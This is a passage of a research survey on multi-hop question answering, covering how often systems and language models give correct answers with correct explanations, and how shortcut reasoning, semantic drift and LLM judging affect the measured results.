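| Shared concepts, similar wording and past cases | 142 (62.8%) | 139 (61.5%) |

The two columns rise together, but by different amounts. Using past cases added 13 accurate central facts but only 5 right answers, so most of the improvement in explanations was not matched by an improvement in answers. This complicates Valentino and colleagues' interpretation that the results confirm better explanations led to better answers. On the larger test set, past cases raised answer accuracy by more, from 50.4% to 55.7%, but the reference explanations for those questions are not public, and the paper has no explanation scores to compare with that gain.

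### Explanations chosen under constraints

CB-ANLI scores central facts separately. ExplanationLP, the 2020 system that uses an optimisation program, scores whole sets of facts. For each answer option, it retrieves a few dozen candidates and sorts them into central facts, which the paper calls abstract facts, and grounding facts. It then searches for the set with the highest total score that obeys these rules:

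- The set always includes the question, joined with the answer option.
- Every chosen fact shares a word with another member of the set.
- The set has no more than a fixed number of central facts, which was two in the later comparisons.
- A grounding fact must link the question to a central fact, or link two central facts to each other.

The total has two parts, one for how relevant each fact is and one for how much the facts overlap in wording:

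score of a set = *a* × (weighted relevance of its facts) + *b* × (weighted overlap between its members)

The formula has nine adjustable weights, which a search procedure sets to maximize the number of correct answers. The weight for overlap between two grounding facts came out at −0.99, close to the largest penalty allowed. This discourages the system from explaining the same word in the question twice and leaves room for facts about other words.

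In the original tests, choosing facts this way roughly doubled the F1 for central facts, from 21.1 to 43.9 with 40 retrieved facts. Some of that gain comes from returning fewer facts, since a list of everything retrieved has low precision.

#### Training the choice of facts

ExplanationLP is hard to combine with a neural network because each fact is either in its chosen set or not. Training a neural network involves measuring how a small change in a weight affects the result, but a small change usually leaves the chosen set the same.

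*Diff-Explainer* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by letting a fact be partly in the set, with a value between 0 and 1, so small changes have small effects. Training can adjust both the network that judges how close two sentences are in meaning and the handful of weights in the scoring formula. However, the best solution with partial facts may not be the best one with whole facts.

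Diff-Comb Explainer (Thayaparan et al., 2022) again requires each fact to be either in or out of the explanation. It finds the exact best set of facts and estimates the missing training signal by interpolating between solutions.

The table compares these systems with several others on WorldTree. TupleILP uses different rules, which match the subjects, verbs and objects of sentences. PathNet links two facts in a single chain. The BERT models read facts from a separate retrieval program, and the table gives that program's precision. Agreement is scored as in the previous section, where an explanation counts as correct if it contains at least one fact from the reference.

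| System | Answer accuracy (test) | Precision at 1 (development) | Precision at 2 (development) | Agreement (development) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathNet | 43.4% | 19.8% | 13.7% | – |
| TupleILP | 49.8% | 40.4% | 31.2% | – |
| TupleILP rules in Diff-Explainer | 63.1% | 40.6% | 32.2% | – |
| BERT-base with retrieved facts | 58.1% | 38.5% | 30.2% | 52.7% |
| BERT-large with retrieved facts | 59.3% | 38.5% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
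| ExplanationLP | 62.6% | 52.0% | 40.4% | 71.1% |
| Diff-Explainer | 71.5% | 56.8% | 41.9% | 72.2% |
| Diff-Comb Explainer | 73.5% | 63.2% | 47.6% | 74.5% |

ExplanationLP's scores come from a later re-run with a better sentence model and a larger version of WorldTree. Its best answer accuracy in the original paper was 56.4%.

Answer accuracy and explanation precision at 1 both rose by about 11 points from ExplanationLP to Diff-Comb Explainer. (The 2022 paper's text gives the gain in precision at 1 as 8.4 points, which doesn't match its table.) But a large gain in answer accuracy doesn't always come with a similar gain in explanation precision. Training TupleILP's rules inside Diff-Explainer raised answer accuracy by 13.3 points, the largest gain in the table from training an existing set of rules, while precision at 1 rose by 0.2 points.

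Training on answers alone can improve explanations. Thayaparan and colleagues trained one version of Diff-Comb Explainer without reference explanations. Its precision at 1 was 61.0%, nine points higher than ExplanationLP's. Adding reference explanations to the training raised precision by another 2.2 points and answer accuracy by 1.4 points.

#### Does higher agreement mean a closer link?

For the BERT models, the answer and the retrieved facts are both right or both wrong on only 51% to 53% of questions. If the two were unrelated, this would happen on 48% to 59% of questions, given BERT-large's answer accuracy and the retrieval program's precision. The BERT figures are therefore consistent with no link between answering correctly and being given a correct fact. Thayaparan and colleagues conclude that black-box models like BERT do not answer according to the explanation provided.

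The constraint systems score 71% to 74%, clearly above chance. The rise from one system to the next is harder to interpret because a more accurate system has a higher chance level. The calculation in the previous section gave Diff-Comb Explainer a kappa between 0.11 and 0.42. The same calculation gives 0.32 to 0.42 for ExplanationLP and 0.22 to 0.41 for Diff-Explainer. The link between correct answers and correct explanations may therefore have stayed the same or weakened while the agreement score rose.

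It also puts joint accuracy for Diff-Comb Explainer at roughly 56% to 72%. This estimate uses the loosest standard of the three studies, counting an explanation as correct if it includes at least one of two reference facts. It also assumes that the system answers development questions as accurately as test questions.

This assumption is shaky. The answer scores in the table come from test questions, but the explanation scores come from development questions because the reference explanations for the test questions are not public. The early version of CB-ANLI answered 62.8% of its development questions correctly and 55.7% of its test questions. A gap of that size would noticeably change any estimate that combines the two sets.

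#### Right answers with no credited fact

Diff-Comb Explainer correctly answered the earlier question about an atom's mass but got no credit for either of the two facts in its explanation. Diff-Explainer gave the same answer with the same two facts. ExplanationLP wrongly chose neutrons and electrons, and its explanation only stated, twice, that neutrons have more mass than an electron.

One of the uncredited facts was at least about atomic mass. A clearer example is a question about which type of precipitation consists of frozen raindrops. Diff-Explainer correctly answered sleet, but its two facts were that snow falls and that precipitation is water falling from the sky, neither of which mentions sleet or freezing. Diff-Comb Explainer gave the same answer with the fact that sleet is raindrops that freeze as they fall.

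A wrong answer could also come with a correct explanation. When asked which graph would best show changes in temperature over 24 hours, PathNet gave the fact that a line graph shows change over time, but chose a circle graph.

Thayaparan and colleagues also tested whether similar questions received similar explanations. They took questions whose reference explanations share at least two facts and measured how many of the facts retrieved for one also appeared in the explanation of the other. The overlap was 14% for ExplanationLP and 33% for Diff-Comb Explainer. Two questions can share two facts and still test different things, so some difference is reasonable, but even the best system usually gave different facts for closely related questions.

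#### More accurate systems without explanations

None of these systems was the most accurate of its time. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science exam questions, Diff-Comb Explainer answered 43.2% correctly. UnifiedQA, a language model trained on many collections of questions, answered 81.1% correctly but gave no explanations. ARC-Challenge has no reference explanations, so the researchers could not measure how many of Diff-Comb Explainer's correct answers had accurate explanations.

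## Why do right answers come with wrong evidence, and wrong answers with right evidence?

A system can reach the right answer in several ways without using the facts in the reference explanation. When asked for evidence, it may then return facts that have little to do with the answer. A system can also have correct facts but give a wrong answer, because the facts don't settle the question or because it combines them wrongly. Much of the research on both failures uses HotpotQA, where researchers can add to the ten paragraphs a system reads, or remove one of the two it needs, and see whether the answer changes.

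### Ways to be right without the right facts

The simplest way is to guess. Suppose a system can work out the answers to half the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest:

accuracy = 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625

share of right answers that are guesses = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.20

One in five of its right answers is then a lucky guess, and any explanation given with it is right only by accident. Some questions without listed options can also be guessed. "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" has only two possible answers. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that read one paragraph at a time and so could not compare two birth dates. The model scored 54 F1 on questions like this, about the same as random guessing.

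A program can also reach the right answer by matching words in the question. One HotpotQA question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the IFFHS, a football statistics body, in 1992. A reader is supposed to work out that the father is Peter Schmeichel and then find his award, World's Best Goalkeeper. As Jiang and Bansal (2019) point out in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, a program can find the award without knowing that Peter is Kasper's father, by looking for a sentence that contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992".

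A system can also find the answer by elimination. Another question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the system can answer without knowing who was in the film.

Language models can also answer from what they learned during training. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?" and correctly answered Mike Medavoy without any text to read. If the model had also cited an irrelevant passage, its answer would still have been correct.

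Finally, a question can sometimes be answered from only one of the facts labelled as evidence. One HotpotQA question asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the fact about its founding is enough to identify him. A system that returns only this fact loses recall for omitting the shipbuilding fact, but the flaw is in the question, which includes an unnecessary clue.

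### Semantic drift

A system that gathers several facts can also go wrong through semantic drift, in which each added fact is connected to the one before, but the chain moves away from the question. For example, a system might start from a question about the stages of plant growth and add a fact because it shares the word "seed". If that fact is about seed funding for a company, the next one may be about investors. The system may still choose the right answer because of one good fact near the start, but the rest of its explanation will be spurious.

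*Multi-hop Inference for Sentence-level TextGraphs* (Jansen, 2018) measured how often two sentences that share a noun, verb or adjective are useful together. The study used 14 elementary science questions, each on a different topic, and three collections of sentences. Jansen collected 9,784 manual ratings of how likely a sentence was to help explain the correct answer, on a four-point scale from highly likely to off-topic.

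In one question, about the main purpose of a peach tree's flowers, the answer is to attract bees for pollination. The sentence "The average life span of a worker bee is 1 year" shares a word with the answer but is off-topic. A sentence saying that the flower contains the pollen and eggs got the highest rating.

Jansen then looked at pairs of sentences that form an unbroken path from question to answer. One sentence shares a word with the question, the other shares a word with the answer, and the two share a further word with each other.

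| Collection | Sentences | Pairs with both sentences rated highly | Pairs with both rated at least possibly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences written to explain science questions | 1,364 | 13.4% | 21.0% |
| Two exam study guides | 2,503 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Simple Wikipedia | 848,920 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

A larger collection is more likely to contain the needed facts, but it also contains far more sentences that share a word by coincidence. Requiring the two sentences in a pair to share at least two more words raised the study guides' figure from 3.0% to 12.5%, but left far fewer pairs to choose from.

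Explanations in this field usually need more than two facts, so Jansen estimated the odds for four. In the study guides, 3.8% of sentences sharing one word with the question were at least possibly useful, as were 11.5% of those sharing one word with the answer. For the sentences in between, the figure was 3.5%:

0.038 × 0.035 × 0.035 × 0.115 = 0.0000054, or about 1 in 187,000

The same calculation for Simple Wikipedia gives about 1 in 17 million. Both numbers are rough. The 3.5% comes from only 268 sentences, about nine of them useful. The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, but the results for pairs suggest otherwise. Multiplying 3.8% by 11.5% gives 0.4%, yet 6.6% of connected pairs had two useful sentences. The true odds for four facts are therefore probably better than 1 in 187,000, though still very poor.

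These odds are for a program that follows shared words at random. The ranking systems in the TextGraphs competitions did much better because they learned from human explanations which facts tend to be useful. But given Jansen's numbers, a chain of shared words is weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

### Early tests of multi-hop reading

In 2019 and 2020, several teams tested whether models that did well on HotpotQA were combining facts. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use versions of the tests.

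Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and kept the one from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain an answer. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system they listed scored 69.8. It still scored 52.1 when they cut each question to five words, starting from the question word.

People could also answer many questions without all the evidence. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, in which two paragraphs are linked by a person, place or thing that the question doesn't name. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. A different group, who saw the paragraph with the answer but not the one linked to it, scored 82.1. The researchers also examined 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs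 offered no plausible alternative answer, and in 26 the question contained more clues than needed. Most of the rest were not multi-hop questions.

Jiang and Bansal changed the text rather than the models. One question asks where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. He worked for Tata Consultancy Services, which is based in Mumbai. They copied the paragraph about the company, gave the copy a different company name, and changed Mumbai to Delhi. The right answer is still Mumbai, but a program that only looks for a headquarters now finds both Mumbai and Delhi.

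With such copies added, a standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96% of the cases where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from one of the false paragraphs. The score of a version also trained to identify supporting facts fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%. Jiang and Bansal infer that learning to find the evidence encourages a model to follow both steps. However, training on the false paragraphs raised the standard model's score back to 37.7%, so some of the loss came from the text being unfamiliar.

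#### Correct evidence can also be found by shortcut

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, tested how much of its score a model could get without connecting facts, which they call disconnected reasoning. They ran the model twice, each time removing a different one of the two necessary paragraphs, and kept the more confident answer. Since the model never saw both paragraphs together, it could not have combined them.

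XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on the normal test. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but an estimated 17.5 points. A much simpler model had about the same number of points that disconnected reasoning could not account for, so most of XLNet's advantage over it came from better shortcuts.

They also applied the test to supporting facts, combining the evidence the model picked in the two runs. A version of XLNet trained for this test scored 91.2 F1 at finding the right paragraphs and 75.7 at finding the right sentences. A system can therefore return the right answer with the right supporting facts, and get full marks on HotpotQA's joint score, without connecting the facts.

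Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this estimate. If a model has already learned the missing fact and correctly connects it to the text, the test still counts its answer as disconnected.

#### Failing the parts of a question

One HotpotQA question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …?*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) report that a system correctly answered 1999 but, when asked which film that was, answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

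They split 1,000 bridge questions into two parts like this, checked the parts by hand, and tested three systems on them. Between 50% and 60% of the questions that a system answered correctly had at least one part it got wrong. Accepting near matches lowers the range to about 38% to 49%. Most often, the system got the first part wrong and the second right, as one would expect if it found the answer by matching words in the second half of the question.

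Some of these failures may only reflect unfamiliar wording. One system answered 58% of the whole questions correctly but only 49% of the second parts, even though the second part always has the same answer as the whole question. The second parts should have been easier because they are shorter, so the system may have adapted too closely to long questions.

### Closing the shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to prevent shortcuts by building questions from smaller ones. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was (Sam Nujoma) with one about who succeeded him (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Before joining two questions, they gave a trained model the second one with the linking name blanked out, and discarded the pair if the model could still answer. They also discarded the pair if a model could answer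 the first question without reading anything.

The filtering is this strict because long questions can reward shortcuts. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *k* steps right with probability *p*ᵏ. If it jumps straight to the last step, it is right with some probability *r*, however many steps there are. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, careful reasoning succeeds 66% of the time, so a shortcut with *r* = 0.7 would score higher.

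The finished collection had about 25,000 questions, each with two to four steps and 20 paragraphs. A model limited to one paragraph scored 30 F1 points lower than on earlier collections. People scored 78.0 and the best model 49.8, a gap about three times as large as on earlier collections. Some shortcuts remained, since repeating the check on the finished questions would have rejected 21% of the final steps.

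#### Wrong derivations behind GPT-4's answers

These tests only show that a model could do without some of the evidence. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) examined the evidence itself in *マルチホップ QAの根拠情報を用いた LLMの “偽”正解の分析* (an analysis of "false" correct answers from language models). They used multi-hop questions annotated with the facts that lead to each answer, and checked GPT-4's derivations for errors. Its accuracy was 60%, but only 40% when they excluded the third of its right answers that had an error in the derivation. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 40% is weak evidence about current models.

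#### Invented facts and false trails

To rule out answers reached from memory or by elimination, Yun and colleagues had a language model rewrite the supporting paragraphs of MuSiQue questions, replacing the real intermediate and final answers with invented names. They then added false chains of facts that split off from the correct chain at different steps and end in a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, such as another person or place.

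Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 59.1% exact match with the original evidence, 50.9% with the invented names and 47.7% with the false trails added. (The last figure is 44.3% in the same paper's main results.) The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.0% to 24.8% and then 19.3%. Given only the question, both models scored zero, so neither could have recalled the invented answers.

The first drop may have occurred because the model's memory had been supplying some of the original answers, or because it interfered with the new ones. The questions still name real people and places, so a model that remembers the truth has to ignore it and follow the text. Longer questions were also harder, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 43.5% on two-step questions to 31.1% on four-step ones, but the longer questions had more false trails.

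#### Removing one step at a time

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on recent models. They took questions that a model answered correctly, removed the evidence for one step, and asked again. Their behavioral necessity rate (BNR) is the share of removals that make the answer wrong, averaged over questions. For example, a four-step question scores 0.5 if two of its four removals make the answer wrong. As a control, they removed a similar amount of irrelevant text.

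The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of questions that combine Wikipedia articles. The last two rows cover collections with misleading chains added.

| Questions | Accuracy with full text | Irrelevant text removed | One step removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
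| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

On HotpotQA, the answer stayed correct after about five in six removals. Even on MuSiQue, which was filtered to exclude questions that 2021 models could answer using shortcuts, it stayed correct after nearly three in four.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced names in the question as well as in the evidence, so that real-world memories would not get in the way. They also split some facts into several pieces and added complete competing chains. BNR rose to 94.4%, while the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. A smaller test on 73 questions separates the effects of these changes:

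| Version | Accuracy | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| New names and rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with one type of competing chain | 88–90% | 85–87% |
| The same, with both types | 82.8% | 91.3% |

New names and rewritten evidence lowered the models' accuracy by only two points but more than doubled BNR. The models could evidently follow the steps when they had to, but on the original questions they often had an alternative, such as memory or a clue elsewhere in the text. Older models' accuracy fell much further on the full version, with GPT-4o dropping from 71.2% to 16.4%.

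Tao and colleagues tested 16 models on a harder version with prompts of up to about 575,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and Kimi K2.6 answered 26.1%. All 16 models scored between 58% and 72% on the existing questions used as a starting point, so most of the difference between them did not show up there.

Because BNR is low on these benchmarks, a right answer isn't a sign that the model needed the annotated facts. But a low BNR doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence, since it may use a passage when one is provided and fall back on memory when the passage is missing.

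### Right evidence, wrong answer

Correct facts can lead to a wrong answer if they fit more than one option, as in the earlier rock question. Systems that score each option separately are especially prone to this. A fact that fits two options equally well raises both scores by about the same amount, so small differences in wording can decide the answer.

In an example from Tao and colleagues, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in the Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. The two facts about museums are true and relevant to where the son's manuscript is, but they can't settle the question without the missing facts about who wrote what. On the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, 64% to 70% of wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing chain. The researchers scored only the answers, so their results don't show how often the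 models had also found the correct facts.

#### Incomplete sets

An explanation can also consist entirely of correct facts but lack one that matters. The removal test gives an idea of how much a missing fact can affect answers. When Tao and colleagues took away the evidence for one step of a MuSiQue question and left everything else the models needed, the share of wrong answers rose from 12.6% to 34.6%.

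A system may not detect that a fact it needs is missing. Trivedi and colleagues use a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The answer is India, and the two necessary facts both give the year 1947. If the fact about the Cold War is missing, a system that picks each fact separately keeps the fact about India and adds one about a different war that began in 1950, because it never compares the years.

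The reference evidence is sometimes incomplete. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to break the reference passages into simple statements and look for a connected path to the answer. The model found no path for 3% of the questions checked in HotpotQA, 7% in 2WikiMultiHopQA and 14% in MuSiQue. Some of these failures may be the model's mistakes, but where a link really is missing, a system could return all the reference evidence and still have no sound way to reach the answer.

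#### Faulty combination

A system can have every necessary fact and still draw the wrong conclusion, as in the earlier example of the dark room. Tang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often this happens. Their three systems got both parts right but the whole question wrong on 3% to 5% of all questions, or 9% to 18% of those on which they got both parts right.

Kwon and colleagues tried to catch such errors as they happen. One language model answers a question step by step, and a second checks each step against the passages before the first continues. The checker looks for loops and disconnected steps, names or relations that the passages don't support, and steps that link the right things by the wrong relation. It also flags reasoning that reaches the wrong answer even though every step is valid.

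The passages always included the reference evidence, so the models already had what they needed for most questions. Using a trained checker on the models' steps still raised answer accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the strongest alternative. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Part of the benefit may come from the checker's training, which used examples from the same three benchmarks. But the gain suggests that a good share of the original wrong answers came from misusing the evidence provided.

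## How often are correct answers from language models explained correctly?

The share of correct answers that come with correct explanations depends on the model, the questions and the grading standard. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific figures. Depending on the model, between 32% and 88% of correct answers came with an explanation that got every required fact right. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested three small models on school science questions using a different standard, and about 49% of their correct answers met it.

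The school science result covers only Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These models came out in 2023 and 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Lu and colleagues tested newer models, but mostly small or cheap ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest models in the studies below, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were tested on an economics exam. None of these numbers is a safe estimate for the flagship models of late 2026.

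### Grading free text

When a system picks facts from WorldTree, a program can compare its choice with the reference. But a language model writes its explanation in its own words, so somebody has to read it. Some researchers split the explanation into steps and grade each one. Others list in advance what a correct explanation must get right and check only those points.

A free-text explanation can contain an error or an omission. Suppose a model correctly answers "friction" to the question about the child on the ice. If it adds that friction makes sliding objects speed up, the explanation contains an error. If it adds only that friction prevents slipping, the explanation is true but leaves out how. Grading step by step catches the error but can miss the omission, because the grader marks only the steps that are present. Grading against a list of required points can catch both, as long as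 the grader records errors and omissions separately.

#### How far to trust an LLM judge

Reading thousands of explanations takes a long time, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's work. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge's grades with human grades. The researchers collected 2,598 responses to multi-hop reading questions, each with numbered reasoning steps and an answer. Two people graded every response. They disagreed on almost a third, and another person settled those disagreements. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded the same responses.

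The judge matched the final human verdict on the answer 99.7% of the time and on whether every step had support 97.3% of the time. The two people had agreed with each other about the steps on only 89.9% of responses, but this comparison makes the judge look better than it should because the final verdicts had already been corrected. The judge was also slightly too strict. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, it put the share of fully reliable responses 3.9 points lower than people did.

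Other agreement figures are weaker evidence. Advani reports a kappa of 0.657 for grading steps, but this measures agreement among three LLM judges, so a mistake that all three make would raise it. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) found that two LLM judges agreed 97.6% of the time in the economics exam, but this figure covers only final answers, which are easier to grade than reasoning.

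A judge that only compares each step of an explanation with the source text will miss an answer that contradicts the explanation. For one of Chu and colleagues' questions, Qwen3-8B had to say whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It wrote, correctly, that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. Each of these steps matches the source text, but the model then answered *Please Give*.

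Chu and colleagues tested three such checkers, set so that they wrongly flagged no more than 5% of sound responses. The best one flagged 41% of the responses with an unsupported step. But none flagged more than 11% of the responses whose steps were all supported but whose reasoning pursued the wrong target or failed to establish the answer. Separate checks for these two faults did better. One flagged 67% of the responses that pursued the wrong target, and the other flagged 57% of the responses whose reasoning established the correct answer but that gave a different one.

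### School science questions and the choice of threshold

Advani gives an example of a right answer with wrong reasoning. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gives the result as 12, which is the correct answer. It should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two mistakes cancel out.

To measure how common this is, Advani had LLM judges give each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The score for an explanation is the average over its steps, and Advani called an explanation flawed if its score was below 0.8. One wrong step in four is enough to fail, but one wrong step in five is not:

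(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.80

The table shows how often correct answers had flawed reasoning by this standard. ARC contains school science exam questions, and GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems.

| Model | ARC | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.8% | 44.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.4% | 62.7% | 83.8% |
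| Average | 51.4% | 55.4% | 67.9% |

An explanation with three good steps and one bad one counts as flawed, just like one in which every step is wrong. Without the distribution of scores, a reader can't tell from the 51.4% for ARC which kind was more common.

The threshold also affects short and long explanations differently. Suppose each step is either fully right or fully wrong, with a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The next table compares Advani's rule with a stricter one that requires every step to be right.

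| Steps in the explanation | Fail with an average below 0.8 | Fail if any step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 8% | 41% |
| 8 | 19% | 57% |
| 10 | 7% | 65% |

The strict rule penalises longer explanations because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Averaging mostly removes this penalty, since one bad step lowers the average less in a long explanation.

This matters for the result on Qwen-2.5-7B, which had the highest share of flawed reasoning in every column even though Advani considers it relatively strong. Advani suggests that it makes more errors because it writes longer explanations. With an averaged score, length alone would not raise the share of flawed reasoning. Length could raise it if later steps were worse than earlier ones, and Advani found that errors came, on average, a little past the middle of an explanation.

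Advani also tried to improve the reasoning. Supplying correct background text raised the scores on HotpotQA by 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, but made almost no difference on ARC. Asking the models to criticise or verify their own reasoning lowered the scores in 78% of the comparisons.

### Questions about scientific figures

Lu and colleagues wrote 2,650 multiple-choice questions about figures with several panels, mostly from biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. Many of the questions are multi-hop. For example, one requires identifying a study arm from its sensory results at six months, then finding the same arm's motor results at twelve months in another panel. The models received the figure, descriptions of its panels and four options, and had to choose one and briefly explain why.

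For 251 of the questions, Lu and colleagues also checked the explanations. Their judge, GPT-6 Astra, had the source figure and a reference record that people had reviewed, and looked for four facts:

- **Object:** does the explanation pick the right thing, such as the right material or group?
- **Condition:** does it use the right treatment, time or rule of comparison?
- **Binding:** does it follow the chosen object to the matching data in another panel?
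- **Query:** is the reading, comparison or calculation correct at the place the explanation points to?

The judge assessed the last two relative to the object the model had chosen. In a question about cell shapes, for example, Qwen3.5-35B made an error about the object by choosing human cells instead of mouse cells, but it made no reading error because it correctly found the longest bar in the plot for human cells.

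Each fact could be correct, wrong, missing or unclear. Lu and colleagues counted an explanation as fully correct only if all four facts were correct, and as containing an error if at least one was wrong. The rest are incomplete. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Right answers out of 251 | All four facts correct | At least one error | Incomplete | Share of right answers with an error |
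|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 190 | 166 | 16 | 8 | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 181 | 144 | 34 | 3 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 179 | 157 | 19 | 3 | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 173 | 143 | 30 | 0 | 17.3% |
| Grok 4.3 (reasoning off) | 154 | 123 | 27 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 152 | 121 | 30 | 1 | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 135 | 90 | 28 | 17 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 134 | 87 | 46 | 1 | 34.3% |
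| GPT-4o | 133 | 94 | 33 | 6 | 24.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 132 | 92 | 36 | 4 | 27.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 125 | 73 | 41 | 11 | 32.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 123 | 82 | 38 | 3 | 30.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 116 | 48 | 56 | 12 | 48.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 113 | 36 | 64 | 13 | 56.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 111 | 49 | 49 | 13 | 44.1% |

Across all models, 70% of correct answers had a fully correct explanation, 25% had one with an error, and 5% had an incomplete one. Counting incomplete explanations as failures would raise the failure rate from 8.4% to 12.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 20.7% to 33.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but Qwen3.5-35B would stay at 17.3%.

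Misreading the data was the most common error for every model. For instance, InternVL3.5-38B chose the right protein state but estimated the change in its population at about −10 percentage points, when the figure shows about −6. It still picked the correct option because its estimate was close enough.

#### More accurate models made fewer errors in their explanations

Across the 15 models, the correlation between answer accuracy and the share of correct answers whose explanations contain an error is −0.86, and the rank correlation is −0.93. On average, models with answer accuracy 10 points higher had an error share about 11 points lower. Among these models, answer accuracy is therefore a good guide to which ones explain their correct answers well.

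Guessing could explain much of this pattern. If each model guessed among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, about 41% of Molmo2-8B's right answers would be lucky guesses, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Their measured error shares are 57% and 8%. A control experiment also suggests that the weaker models often answered without using the figure. On 247 questions, InternVL3.5-8B answered 36% correctly with the figure and 31% without it, compared with 67% and 35% for Qwen3.5-35B.

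Despite the correlation, models with similar answer accuracy can differ in how often they explain their correct answers correctly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered two more questions correctly than GPT-5.4 mini, but gave 13 fewer correct answers with a fully correct explanation. Its joint accuracy was therefore 57.4%, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Lu and colleagues present this as a reversed ranking, but the two models were practically tied on answers, and GPT-5.4 mini answered more accurately on the full set of 2,650 questions (67.6% compared with 63.9%). The difference in explanation errors, 34 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 19 for GPT-5.4 mini, is harder to attribute to chance.

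These results call for caution because the judge comes from the same company as GPT-5.4 mini, and the main paper doesn't report how often the judge agrees with human graders. The judge checks four facts in each explanation, so even small mistakes would matter, especially for the best models. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of correct facts, it would wrongly flag about 4% of sound explanations. That would account for about seven of the 16 errors it found in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's explanations of right answers.

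#### Telling a model where to look

Lu and colleagues then used 57 questions to test what would fix the explanations. Some prompts included a hint that named the right object and conditions but not the measurement. Others included enlarged, overlapping sections of the figure. The researchers counted how often a model read the correct value for the correct object.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-35B, correct readings out of 57 | Qwen3.5-4B, correct readings out of 57 |
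|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 25 |
| Hint | 42 | 32 |
| Hint and enlarged sections | 39 | 36 |

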